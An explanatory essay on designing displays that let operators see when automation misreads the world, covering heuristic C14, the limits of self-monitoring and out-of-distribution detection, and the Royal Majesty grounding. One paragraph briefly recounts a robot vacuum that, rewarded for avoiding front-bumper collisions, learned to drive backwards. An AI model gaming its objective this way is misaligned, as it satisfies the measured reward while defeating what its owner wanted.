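# Designing displays that let people see when an automated system has the world wrong

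## What such a display must show

An automated system acts on a model of the world, made up of the inputs, assumptions, thresholds and rules it uses to determine what is happening. An autopilot's model includes the altitude from its sensors, and a heart monitor's includes the rate below which a heartbeat counts as dangerous. The model can be wrong from the start or go out of date, and the system may keep acting as if the model were correct. This is misalignment with the world, a mismatch between the system's model and the actual situation. Most people who study it work in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, or in cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and their machines as a single working unit. One of their practical problems is deciding what a display must show so that the person in charge can see that the model is wrong, see how, and then correct it or work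 around it.

Suppose a marathon runner spends a night on a hospital ward after minor surgery. Her resting heart rate has been 42 beats a minute for years. The bedside monitor sounds whenever the rate is below 50, so it sounds all night. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses a similar patient to show how much context adds to a signal (the figures of 42 and 50 are only for illustration).

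A nurse who hears a tone and reads "heart rate 42, low" learns only that the patient's heart rate is below the alarm limit. The rate may have dropped from 75 in the last ten minutes, which could be an emergency, or it may be usual for this patient. The nurse has to walk to the bed every time, or else she starts to ignore the sound. A better display would also plot the past twelve hours, mark the patient's usual resting rate from her records, and draw the limit as a line. If the plot is flat at 42, the usual rate is also 42, and the limit is 50, the nurse can see that nothing has happened to the patient and that the limit is too high for this patient, so she knows to ask for a lower one.

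The same screen also helps when no alarm sounds. If the runner's rate climbs to 80 before dawn, it has nearly doubled, but the monitor stays silent because 80 is normal for most adults. On the plot, the climb is hard to miss. Morey, Rayo and their colleague David Woods imagine a similar case in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Alarms have been going off for hours, most of them for nothing, and an AI dashboard rates one patient "low risk". The nurse moves on, and she doesn't notice that the patient's heart rate has been creeping up for several hours until after the patient's oxygen has plunged.

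### The requirement and its minimum content

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo give fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for designing and checking a display. Under one of them, C14, displays must show users how an automated system is misaligned to the world, "even when the automated system is unaware" of it. They argue that automation cannot reliably determine this for itself. Somebody else, usually a person, therefore has to be able to recognise when and how the system is misaligned.

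As Jalaeian and colleagues word C14, the display must at minimum convey the current state of the world, how and why the system is interpreting that state as it does, and how the interpretation departs from the world. In the runner's case, the state of the world is a steady heart rate of 42, which is about what this patient's heart rate always is. The system interprets this as "dangerously slow" because 42 is below its limit of 50. That interpretation departs from the world because the limit is based on an ordinary resting rate, which this patient does not have.

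Much work on making AI understandable focuses on the middle item. A local explanation describes why the system gave a particular output, and another of the fourteen heuristics is to provide one, including the data under analysis, the method of computation and the system's confidence in the result. For the runner, the local explanation would be that the alarm sounded because 42 is below 50. That is accurate, and the monitor could justifiably report 99% confidence in it, but it wouldn't help the nurse because the computation didn't use the fact she needs, which is the runner's usual rate.

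To bring in facts of that sort, Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing the system's output in three kinds of context. One is how the data the system is using compares with the data available in the world. The monitor uses a single number, while people on the ward also have the patient's history and blood pressure, and can see that she is asleep. Under a related heuristic, the display sorts data into what both the people and the automation have, what only the people have, what only the automation has, and what neither has. The last category is easy to forget, but if nobody has recorded the runner's usual rate, a blank space where it should be prompts the nurse to ask.

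They also want the display to show the system's current goal priorities against the alternatives. C14 includes no example, but the alarm can serve as one. Whoever chose a limit of 50 preferred many false alarms to one missed emergency. That may be sensible on a quiet ward, but where one nurse covers thirty beds and alarms sound constantly, it may cause her to miss the emergency anyway. A display could make this trade-off visible by showing the current limit beside, say, the number of alarms that a limit of 40 would have produced overnight. Priorities matter more in systems with several modes, because each mode can have its own goals, so the same screen and inputs can lead to different behaviour.

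The remaining kind of context is the system's model of the world. The monitor's model is little more than the limit, which a line across the plot is enough to show. When a system has a richer model, the designer has to choose what to draw, perhaps the system's estimate of the vehicle's position or its assumptions about the weather for the next six hours.

### Why the comparison falls to a person

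The last part of the minimum content, the difference between the system's picture and the actual situation, is very hard to supply literally, because computing it requires a better picture than the system's. A monitor that already had the better picture could act on it, leaving no difference to display. Automatic checks do catch some errors, for instance when two sensors disagree, but only the kinds a designer anticipated. For other errors, the display can only show the system's interpretation beside the evidence and let the person compare them.

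Jalaeian and colleagues' practical advice is much the same as the rule, but softer. Within two paragraphs, the wording changes from "must convey" to the claim that related information on the display "may give clues" about when and how the automation is misaligned. This is probably the most anyone could ask for. A designer cannot promise that the user will notice a given error, but can put the relevant evidence on the screen in a form that makes a mismatch easy to see.

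In this line of research, a situated display sets the machine's output beside the data and context a person needs to judge whether the output fits. Judging whether a machine suits the situation at hand is called machine fitness assessment. The nurse makes such an assessment when she looks at the plot and concludes that the limit is wrong for this patient. Her conclusion is more useful than a general decision to trust or distrust the monitor because it applies only to one function, one patient and one night, so she can go on relying on the same monitor for the man in the next bed.

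A designer who works this way does not have to foresee every error, but does have to guess which evidence would expose many different ones. The patient's own baseline is a good choice because it exposes a limit that is wrong for a marathon runner, a child, or someone on drugs that slow the heart, even if the monitor's manufacturer never considered such patients. An ecological interface applies the idea to whole plants and processes by drawing the physical or functional constraints of the work so that operators can see when one is broken. If water is flowing into a tank faster than it flows out and the indicated level is falling, there is a leak or an instrument is wrong. An operator who sees all three quantities in one drawing can tell this without a dedicated alarm.

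The evidence must also be independent, meaning that it does not pass through the sensor or model in doubt. On the runner's screen, the twelve-hour trace comes from the same electrodes as the alarm. If the monitor were picking up only every second beat, the trace would be wrong in the same way as the alarm, and would look flat and plausible. The runner's usual rate in the records does not depend on tonight's electrodes, and neither does a pulse that the nurse counts at the wrist.

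In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent sensors or checks wrong in the same way. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) reports on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis found that hidden couplings in a complex suite of automation can expose deliberate redundancies to this kind of failure. It also found that the cues available to flight crews can be too ambiguous or unreliable for them to diagnose what the automation is doing, which is the gap C14 is meant to close.

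The comparison takes time. Jalaeian and colleagues insist that people must have both the ability and the time to monitor the automation, and a nurse with thirty alarms an hour may have neither. Even with all the evidence on the screen, a person may still go along with the machine. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that in the Ohio State group's experiment, nurses' judgement got much worse when the AI prediction was badly wrong, even when the explanatory data shown with it did not support it. Putting the evidence next to the output seems necessary, but it is not always enough.

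### How a system comes to be out of line with the world

Jalaeian and colleagues distinguish automation anomalies from data anomalies. Automation anomalies occur when the system's internal models or processing do not match the environment, because of a software bug, an outdated algorithm, miscalibration or oversimplification. Data anomalies are unexpected patterns in the data the system is processing, and they may be errors, outliers or the first sign of a real trend. The paper also gives the examples of a self-driving car with mud on its sensors and a smart irrigation system that keeps watering through a rainy season.

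| Case | What the system takes to be true | What is true | What could reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart monitor, marathon runner | The patient's heart is dangerously slow | 42 is her normal resting rate | Her usual rate, shown beside the alarm |
| Self-driving car, muddy sensors | Obstacles fill the road | The road is clear | The obstacles the car has detected, beside a view of the road from outside the muddy sensors |
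| Irrigation controller, rainy season | The ground needs water | Rain has already soaked it | Recent rainfall, beside the watering schedule |

The runner's alarm is an automation anomaly, since every reading is correct and only the limit is wrong. The muddy car is most naturally a data anomaly, because its software might do well with a clean view. The irrigation system could be either, because Jalaeian and colleagues attribute the overwatering to "outdated algorithms or lack of data". The boundary will often blur like this, but the distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A person who suspects the rule needs to see and change it, while a person who suspects the data needs a second source. A strange pattern in the data may also be real, in which case the right response is to attend to the patient and leave the equipment alone.

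Several more specific terms describe how a mismatch arises. Miscalibration is a setting or a stated confidence that does not fit present conditions. Examples are the runner's alarm limit and a system that reports itself "90% sure" but is right 60% of the time. Brittleness means that a system performs well in the conditions it was built for but fails abruptly just outside them. Distribution shift affects systems that learn from examples. It occurs when the data they process in use no longer resemble the data they were trained on, as when a hospital adopts a risk score developed from the records of much younger patients. A model can also become outdated. *A Brief CEDM Perspective on Wielding Models to Cope With Complexity*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes misalignment with the world as a model "becoming stale" while the thing it represents changes.

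Writing about AI usually uses "misalignment" in a different sense, to mean a mismatch between an AI's goals and human values or intentions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the extreme case, a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control, and notes that studies have not shown deployed frontier models to have one. In a story in Quanta Magazine, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The robot started driving backwards. Its information was accurate, since the front bumper was hitting nothing, but the objective was not what its owner wanted. A vacuum cleaner has the opposite problem if it drives into a sofa because someone moved the sofa after the map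 was made. The two senses are close when it comes to goal priorities, since a priority that suited yesterday's conditions may not suit today's. Otherwise, a system can have either fault without the other.

### Where the requirement comes from

Woods traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1950 Wiener warned of literal-minded machines. Woods describes such a machine as one that cannot tell whether its model describes "the world it is actually in", so it does the right thing for the world in its model while acting in a different one. Wiener's own images in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a djinnee in a bottle and a fisherman who asks heaven for too many favours, fit the problem of badly chosen wishes at least as well. Literal-mindedness covers both problems, because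 a machine that takes its instructions literally will probably take its sensors literally too. Wiener's later essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* adds a point that bears directly on displays. People may be able to criticise a machine in principle, yet understand what it did only long after the criticism could have helped.

*A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich, Woods and a colleague, 2002) moved from a warning to a division of labour. It responded to the Fitts list, a much-used table from 1951 of what people do better and what machines do better, which in their view dwelt too much on human shortcomings. Their "un-Fitts list" sets out what each side needs from the other. A machine can recognise a change or an anomaly only within the categories its builders gave it (the runner's monitor has a category for "below 50" and none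 for "athlete"). It therefore needs people to keep it aligned to its context, repair its categories and keep its model in line with reality. People, on this account, are good at noticing context and change. Later work by some of the same researchers is less optimistic. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge in their AI Frontiers article that the nurses in their experiment did not reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were wrong. One possible explanation is that people can notice such errors when the display shows them signs of the error, but this hypothesis needs testing.

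The minimum content of C14 goes back to *The Need for Machine Fitness Assessment*, a short 2020 paper on consumer health devices by Rayo and others, which Jalaeian and colleagues cite for it. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) then listed ten requirements for machines that work jointly with people, and called the list partial and preliminary. Ohio State University describes conveying misalignment as "first and foremost" on the group's preliminary list. It comes last in the set of fourteen because the requirements are numbered by function rather than importance, and C14 falls under coordination, the final category.

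The fourteen heuristics are based on a review of 120 articles on display design, human factors, cognitive systems engineering, cognitive psychology and computer science. Eight practitioners with one to fifteen years' experience tried the preliminary version on five designs, and the team revised it. Thirteen new practitioners then trained in the method and each applied the revised set to two technologies. They scored every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), wrote down their reasons and commented on the wording. The team then revised the set again.

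This procedure tests whether designers can understand and use the heuristics, not whether people catch more errors with a display that satisfies C14 than with one that violates it. The literature supporting C14 is also fairly narrow, since the work cited for each of the three kinds of context is a paper Rayo co-wrote. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation in practice. Rayo told Ohio State's news office that a technology that does well on them "probably still isn't quite ready". He wants tests of joint performance, meaning how well the person and the machine do together, over a range of difficult cases.

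## Why a machine cannot reliably detect its own misalignment

Heuristic C14 assumes that automation cannot reliably detect when it is misaligned with the world. Jalaeian and colleagues support this claim with three citations but neither argue for it nor test it. The claim needs an argument because engineers have built self-checking equipment for decades, and much of it works.

A system checks itself with its own sensors and its own model of the world. If either is wrong, the check can be wrong in the same way. An engineer can add a monitor to catch such errors, but the monitor's inputs and model also have limits. How much harm these limits cause depends on the kind of fault.

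### How a check inherits an error

Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni (2026) describe a small drone in *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design*. It had to fly through an apartment along the walls, staying at least 200 mm away from them. It kept hitting the wall, although they found no fault in the software. At one point the localisation system put the drone 210 mm from the wall when the true distance was 190 mm. The controller compared 210 with 200 and let the drone continue. The safety check worked as designed, but it passed because the distance it used was already wrong.

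Di Placido and colleagues suggest allowing for localisation error by keeping a larger estimated distance. With an allowance of 20 mm, an estimate of 210 mm would have failed the check. But the allowance is another assumption. In the incident they describe, the estimate held at 200 mm while the real distance shrank until the drone hit the wall. By then the error must have been close to 200 mm, so an allowance of 20 mm would have made little difference. To widen its margin as the error grew, a controller would need to measure the error, which it cannot do from the faulty estimate.

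The same reasoning applies beyond drones. Suppose two states of the world, one safe and one dangerous, produce exactly the same data inside a machine. Any check the machine runs is a calculation on those data, so it gives the same result in both states. The machine must therefore either raise a false alarm in the safe state or miss the danger in the other. A faster computer would not help, because the data don't contain the information needed to tell the states apart. The runner's heart monitor has this problem because a healthy athlete and a patient whose heart is failing can both have a rate of 42.

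Adding a monitor helps if it brings in new data or a different model. The monitor also needs checking, as does whatever checks it, but the designer has to stop somewhere, so the last monitor in the chain runs unchecked. Extra monitors are still useful because layers with different weaknesses can catch errors the others miss. If each monitor independently misses 10% of errors, two monitors together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%.

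The trouble comes from errors that all the monitors miss for the same reason. Suppose 2% of errors have a cause that blinds every monitor at once. Then n monitors miss a share of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^n, which is 11.8% for one monitor, 3.0% for two and 2.1% for three. A hundred monitors would still miss 2%. (The figures are only for illustration.)

### What comparing sensors can reveal

Comparing two sensors cannot reveal a constant bias that they share. If the true value is x and both sensors have bias b, both read x + b. Their difference is (x + b) − (x + b) = 0, however large b is.

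If two sensors measure the same true value x and only one is biased, reading b too high, their readings differ by (x + b) − x = b. From this difference, the system can tell that there is a fault and how large it is, but not which sensor has it, because the same two readings would appear if the true value were x + b and the other sensor read b too low. With a third sensor, the system can take a vote.

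Suppose a vaccine fridge has to stay between 2 and 8°C. It has warmed to 9°C, and any faulty thermometer in it reads 5 degrees too low.

| Thermometers | Readings (°C) | What comparing them reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both faulty | 4, 4 | Nothing; the fridge appears to be fine |
| Two, one faulty | 4, 9 | One of them is wrong, but either could be |
| Three, one faulty | 4, 9, 9 | The vote gives 9, which is right |
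| Three, two faulty | 4, 4, 9 | The vote gives 4 and rejects the only sound thermometer |
| Three, all faulty | 4, 4, 4 | Nothing; the fridge appears to be fine |

A vote among sensors works only while most of them are sound, and designers usually justify relying on this by assuming that sensors fail independently. That assumption is false in a common-mode failure, where one cause affects several sensors. For example, three thermometers in a vaccine refrigerator may come from a batch that the factory calibrated against a bad reference, or the same software may convert all three signals incorrectly. Buying different makes removes some shared causes, but a technician may still mount all three next to the cooling element, where each correctly measures air that is colder than the vaccines.

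Even a simple comparison between two sensors helps only if someone builds it in. In some airliner accidents, the automation acted on one faulty sensor although a second one was on board.

### Confidence far from the training data

Systems that learn from examples can also become more confident as conditions move away from those they learned from. For example, a classifier might use one blood measurement, x, rescaled so that 0 is the borderline between healthy and ill, and calculate its confidence that a patient is ill as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This gives 98% confidence at x = 2 and over 99.9% at x = 4, even if all the patients in the training data had values between −2 and 2.

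At x = 1 the formula gives 0.88. If 88% of the training patients with that value were ill, this confidence is correct. At x = 10 it gives 0.999999998, which implies a chance of error of about one in 500 million. But the training data included no one with a value near 10, and the most likely explanation for such a value may be a broken analyser or a result typed in the wrong units. The formula treats every increase in x as more evidence of illness and doesn't account for where the training data stopped.

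Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the score (here 2x) by a constant to make confidence match accuracy on familiar data. Dividing by 4 would lower the confidence at x = 1 to 0.62, which is too low, but still leave it at 0.993 at x = 10.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks assigns high confidence to inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class's score changes linearly. Because the number of regions is finite, a path that moves outward from zero in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. Each class's score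 then changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit. The softmax formula, which converts scores into confidences that add up to 1, therefore gives that class a confidence that approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical slopes in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which is a more serious restriction. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

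Extreme overconfidence far from the training data is a fault of particular designs, and designers can reduce it. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on the distance to stored examples. Far from all of these examples, every score falls to nearly zero, so with K classes the confidence settles at about 1/K, which is the right confidence for a guess made with no information. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on images of noise. This greatly reduced confidence far from the training data and left the test error about the same.

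Inputs much closer to the training data also cause problems. In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues altered test data step by step and found that, under every method they tried, confidence became less accurate as the alterations grew. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, held up best. Those models are long out of date, but more recent work has also raised doubts about the whole approach.

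### Whether a system can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A designer can leave the classifier's confidence as it is and add a separate test, called out-of-distribution detection, of whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when an algorithm can learn such a test from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version that gives the results in more detail.

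The definition of "learnable" covers a set of possible situations, each of which pairs a source of familiar inputs with a source of novel ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar inputs, gets closer and closer to the best result its family of rules allows in every situation as the training data grow.

If a detector must handle every possible situation, no nontrivial family of rules lets it learn to recognize unfamiliar cases reliably, because familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. A heart rate of 42 can come from the athletes in a monitor's training data or from a kind of patient missing from that data. Whether the monitor should accept or flag the reading depends on how common the unfamiliar patients are, which it can't learn from data that contain none of them.

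Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection can be impossible if the family of rules has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) and its rules can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For rules built from fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that no training set could come close to covering them.

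They also prove that detection can be learned in some cases. If the designer has only a finite number of familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, one rule can come close to the best possible performance both at accepting its inputs and at rejecting inputs from every novel source that might accompany it. Their theory also supports detection when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

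*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable in more cases if the definition of learnability is relaxed to let the amount of data an algorithm needs vary from one situation to another. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that detection is possible. It is possible if every novel input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. This rule never accepts a novel input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all the familiar ones. With τ = 1, it would flag the blood value of 10 immediately.

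The guarantee depends on τ, the assumed distance between the familiar inputs and the nearest unfamiliar one. Training data can show how far apart the familiar inputs are, but not how close an unfamiliar one will come. Someone has to set τ from knowledge of the world, and if they set it too high, the detector will accept some unfamiliar inputs as familiar without any sign of trouble.

Most working detectors do not have even this guarantee. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the popular methods measure something other than whether an input is outside the training distribution. Confidence-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its known classes to choose, but a classifier of cats and dogs can be quite sure that an aeroplane is a dog. Feature-based methods measure how far the network's internal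 representation of an input is from those of the training data. But training only rewards a network for representing the differences that separate its own classes, so these methods can miss an input that is unfamiliar in other ways.

In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a feature-based method to detect pictures of dogs as novel. The method scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two overlapped heavily.

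On average across 14 image classifiers, confidence-based methods set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones. A language classifier that was 96.3% accurate on its own task did worse, accepting over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

Detection of novel images improves slowly as models get larger. On a hard set of novel images, the largest model tested still had more than 5% error that no feature-based method could remove, because its features did not separate the novel images from the familiar ones. Adding an "anything else" class and training it on examples can also help, but only partly. In one test, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as novel but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

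A network often contains evidence that an input is unfamiliar even when a detector misses it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) compared a simple linear classifier, trained on labelled examples of the novel class, with detectors fitted only to familiar data. Across 19 settings, the classifier scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector matched it. In the starkest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

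The title overstates this somewhat. On business documents, the ordinary detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.94, far better than guessing, while the reader scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The work is also a preprint by a single independent researcher. Still, it fits Li and colleagues' argument well. A network may hold the information that separates a new class from the old ones, but that information is much easier to pick out with examples of the new class, which nobody has when the class first appears.

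### A second model as the monitor

An operator wants to know whether the system is about to make a mistake, and an input's familiarity is only a proxy for that. The system may handle a strange input correctly or fail on an ordinary one. Some recent monitors are therefore trained to predict errors directly.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for software that finds people in images. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained separately. Two small networks convert both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers. They are trained so that the two lists point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone in the image and in different directions when it has missed someone. Two random lists of that length almost always point in quite different directions, so meaningless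 input should produce a warning by default.

On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted as safe, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding a second model with different training therefore helped. Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same threshold and tested six other kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found an average of only 34.2% of the people. It found 71.4% in bad weather, probably the closest of the six to what a detector in a car or on a building site would encounter, and 11.9% in tattoos.

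The paper reports large margins over older methods, which is accurate for ordinary photographs. But across the six shifted datasets, the monitor's average lead over the best rival is 1.4 percentage points, and a simple nearest-neighbour method does better on sketches and handmade objects. The monitor is most useful on images like those it learned from, so it has the same weakness it was meant to guard against.

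Results for robots are also modest. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares ways of spotting failures by a robot-control model that succeeded in 40.3% of its attempts. Five out-of-distribution detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures correctly identified and the share of non-failures correctly identified, so a coin toss scores 0.5. Language models can also state their confidence in words, but these statements need checking against the facts like any other output.

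### What self-monitoring does catch

There is still a strong case for self-monitoring. One line of code that rejects any value outside −2 to 2 would eliminate the blood classifier's worst error. Many dangerous faults are similarly large and sudden, and an engineer can list them in advance. Methods used for decades catch them well.

A residual monitor uses a model to predict the next reading and raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between prediction and reading, is too large. Suppose the fridge's monitor predicts a steady temperature, raises an alarm at a residual of 1 degree, and moves its estimate one fifth of the way towards each minute's reading. A sudden 5-degree jump in the thermometer's reading triggers the alarm immediately, but if the thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees a minute, the estimate follows it and the residual levels off at 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 degrees. After 100 minutes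 the thermometer is wrong by 10 degrees and no alarm has sounded. Engineers can add a slower test for drift, but then they have to know how fast the real temperature can change.

Satellite navigation has a particularly good self-check. A receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock, so it needs signals from four satellites. With exactly four, it can normally find a position that fits the measurements perfectly even if one of them is wrong. A fifth satellite provides one more equation than there are unknowns, so if one signal is badly wrong, no position fits all the measurements. With a sixth, the receiver can usually work out which satellite to exclude. The classic version of this check assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time, which is reasonable when satellites break down separately. But an attacker can broadcast a full set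 of false signals that agree with each other, and these can pass the check.

The thermometers and the satellites have the same limitation. Their readings are y = Hx + f, where x is the true state, H describes how the sensors respond to it, and f is the fault. If f = Hd for some d, then y = H(x + d), which is exactly what sound sensors would read if the true state were x + d, so no residual can reveal the fault. The simplest example is two thermometers with the same bias.

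Aviation partly solves this problem with ground stations at surveyed positions. Each station compares the satellite signals it receives with those it should receive at that spot, and the network can warn aircraft within seconds. Because the survey does not depend on the satellites, the comparison exposes errors that a receiver could not find alone. The comparison won't expose an error caused by a signal bouncing off a building beside the receiver, because the station is not near that building.

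Ensembles catch inputs for which the training data don't settle the answer, because networks that started from different points tend to disagree on them. This works only if the members err differently. Two blood classifiers with slopes of 2 and 1.5 would both be almost completely confident at x = 10, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. Li and colleagues add that more training data makes the problem worse in one respect, because with enough familiar data the plausible models converge and stop disagreeing even on inputs unlike anything in the data. They illustrate this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, so it is less certain how quickly the effect appears in full ensembles in practice.

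Conformal prediction gives the most exact guarantee. If the truth is known for 99 past cases and the 90th smallest prediction error among them is 6 units, an interval of 6 units either side of the next prediction has at least a 90% probability of containing the truth. This works for any model, however poor, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size.

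The promise of 90% coverage depends on the new case coming from the same source as the old ones. If a sensor has since drifted by 20 units, the interval may nearly always miss the true value while its label still reads 90%. The figure is also an average over cases, so coverage could be 95% for adults and 50% for children. If the true answers arrive later, the system can count its misses, and thirty in a hundred instead of about ten is strong evidence that something has changed. A system with prompt and trustworthy feedback can therefore detect much of its own misalignment after a delay, but a bedside monitor rarely gets such feedback before the nurse has to act.

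### How strong the claim is, and whether people do better

These methods detect misalignment every day. Calling them unreliable is defensible if it means that no self-check covers every way the world can differ from the model, and that the system cannot work out from its own data which differences its checks leave out. A self-check may still be very reliable for a stated list of faults. The drone's controller would have been safe if localisation had stayed as accurate as its designers assumed.

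C14 goes further by assigning the job of detecting misalignment to "other agents (e.g., people)". The argument about identical data applies to people too. A nurse who has only the number 42 and an alarm tone can't detect the misalignment any more reliably than the monitor can. She needs independent evidence, such as the patient's notes. Another machine could also do the job if it had its own evidence, as the ground stations do. A language model that reads the notes might well find the word "marathon" before a busy nurse does.

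A checker with independent evidence can be useful even if it is not very good. In the earlier example, three monitors missed 2.1% of errors, and a fourth would have reduced this only to 2.01%. A person who catches half of what the monitors miss, using evidence that the common cause does not affect, would reduce it to about 1.05%.

People also overrule machines that are right. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A person who catches half of the errors fixes 50. If she also overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 198 errors, and the two together do worse than the machine alone. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she improves on the machine only when she overrules fewer than about 0.5% of its correct decisions. In a hospital they usually aren't, since an unnecessary walk to the bed does much less harm than a missed emergency.

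The evidence that people succeed at this is mixed. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment did not do so reliably. Balachandran describes a human error and its correction. A faulty test made a detector he was auditing seem to have failed completely, with a score of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test counted memos as a novel class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. With memos removed from both, the score rose to 0.911. A person had made the mistake, and no monitor flagged it. Balachandran found it because he knew that a bad detector should score about 0.5, and a score far below that suggested that the test's labels were reversed.

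## The Royal Majesty: a ship that steered by an estimated position

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was heading from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Visibility was ten nautical miles, and the map on the bridge showed the ship on its planned route. At 22:25 it ran onto a sandbank east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles west of that route. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

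The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which ran across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. About an hour after departure, the cable separated from the antenna. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position by taking the last known position and adding the distance and direction travelled since, using data from the speed log and gyrocompass. This estimate did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

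The autopilot went on treating these estimates as satellite fixes. It kept the estimated position on the planned route while the wind and sea carried the ship west-southwest.

### Half a knot of drift

The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the error for "more than 34 hours", which seems to count from the ship's departure, just after noon on 9 June. An automatic logger on the bridge shows the satellite data dropping out at 12:52, returning at 13:09 and stopping permanently at 13:11. The ship therefore drifted 17 nautical miles in about 33.2 hours, an average of 0.51 knots.

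This rate is plausible. The NTSB estimates that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides, which may explain most of the rest.

A drift of half a knot adds up to only 2 miles in a four-hour watch, during which the ship covered 56 miles or more. The wind blew almost at right angles to the ship's course, so at 14 knots the actual path differed from the heading by about 2 degrees. In the open ocean, the officers had nothing nearby to measure this against. Each officer also started from the position the previous one had handed over, which was already off by the earlier drift.

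The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map on the bridge.

### What each component held

When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. Its screen then showed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning. It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, away from the console where the officer on watch usually sat.

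The receiver also marked its data as invalid. Each position it sent carried the label "GP", for GPS, and a status letter, A for valid or V for invalid. Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the GP label during dead reckoning and relied on the letter to show the difference. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position. The company did not program the autopilot to check the letter, and the NTSB concluded that it should have.

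| Component | What it held | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | "DR" on the screen, "invalid" in the data | Officers copied the position and missed the sign |
| Autopilot | Estimates with a GPS label | It steered to keep the estimate on the route |
| Position-fix alarm | Two estimates from the same compass and speed log | They agreed, so the alarm stayed silent |
| Radar map | Route and buoys, placed using the estimated position | The ship appeared to be on course |
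| Course and speed logger | A course of 197° or 0°, when the true course was about 336° | It went on printing these until Boston |
| Loran-C receiver | The ship's true position | No component compared it with the GPS position |

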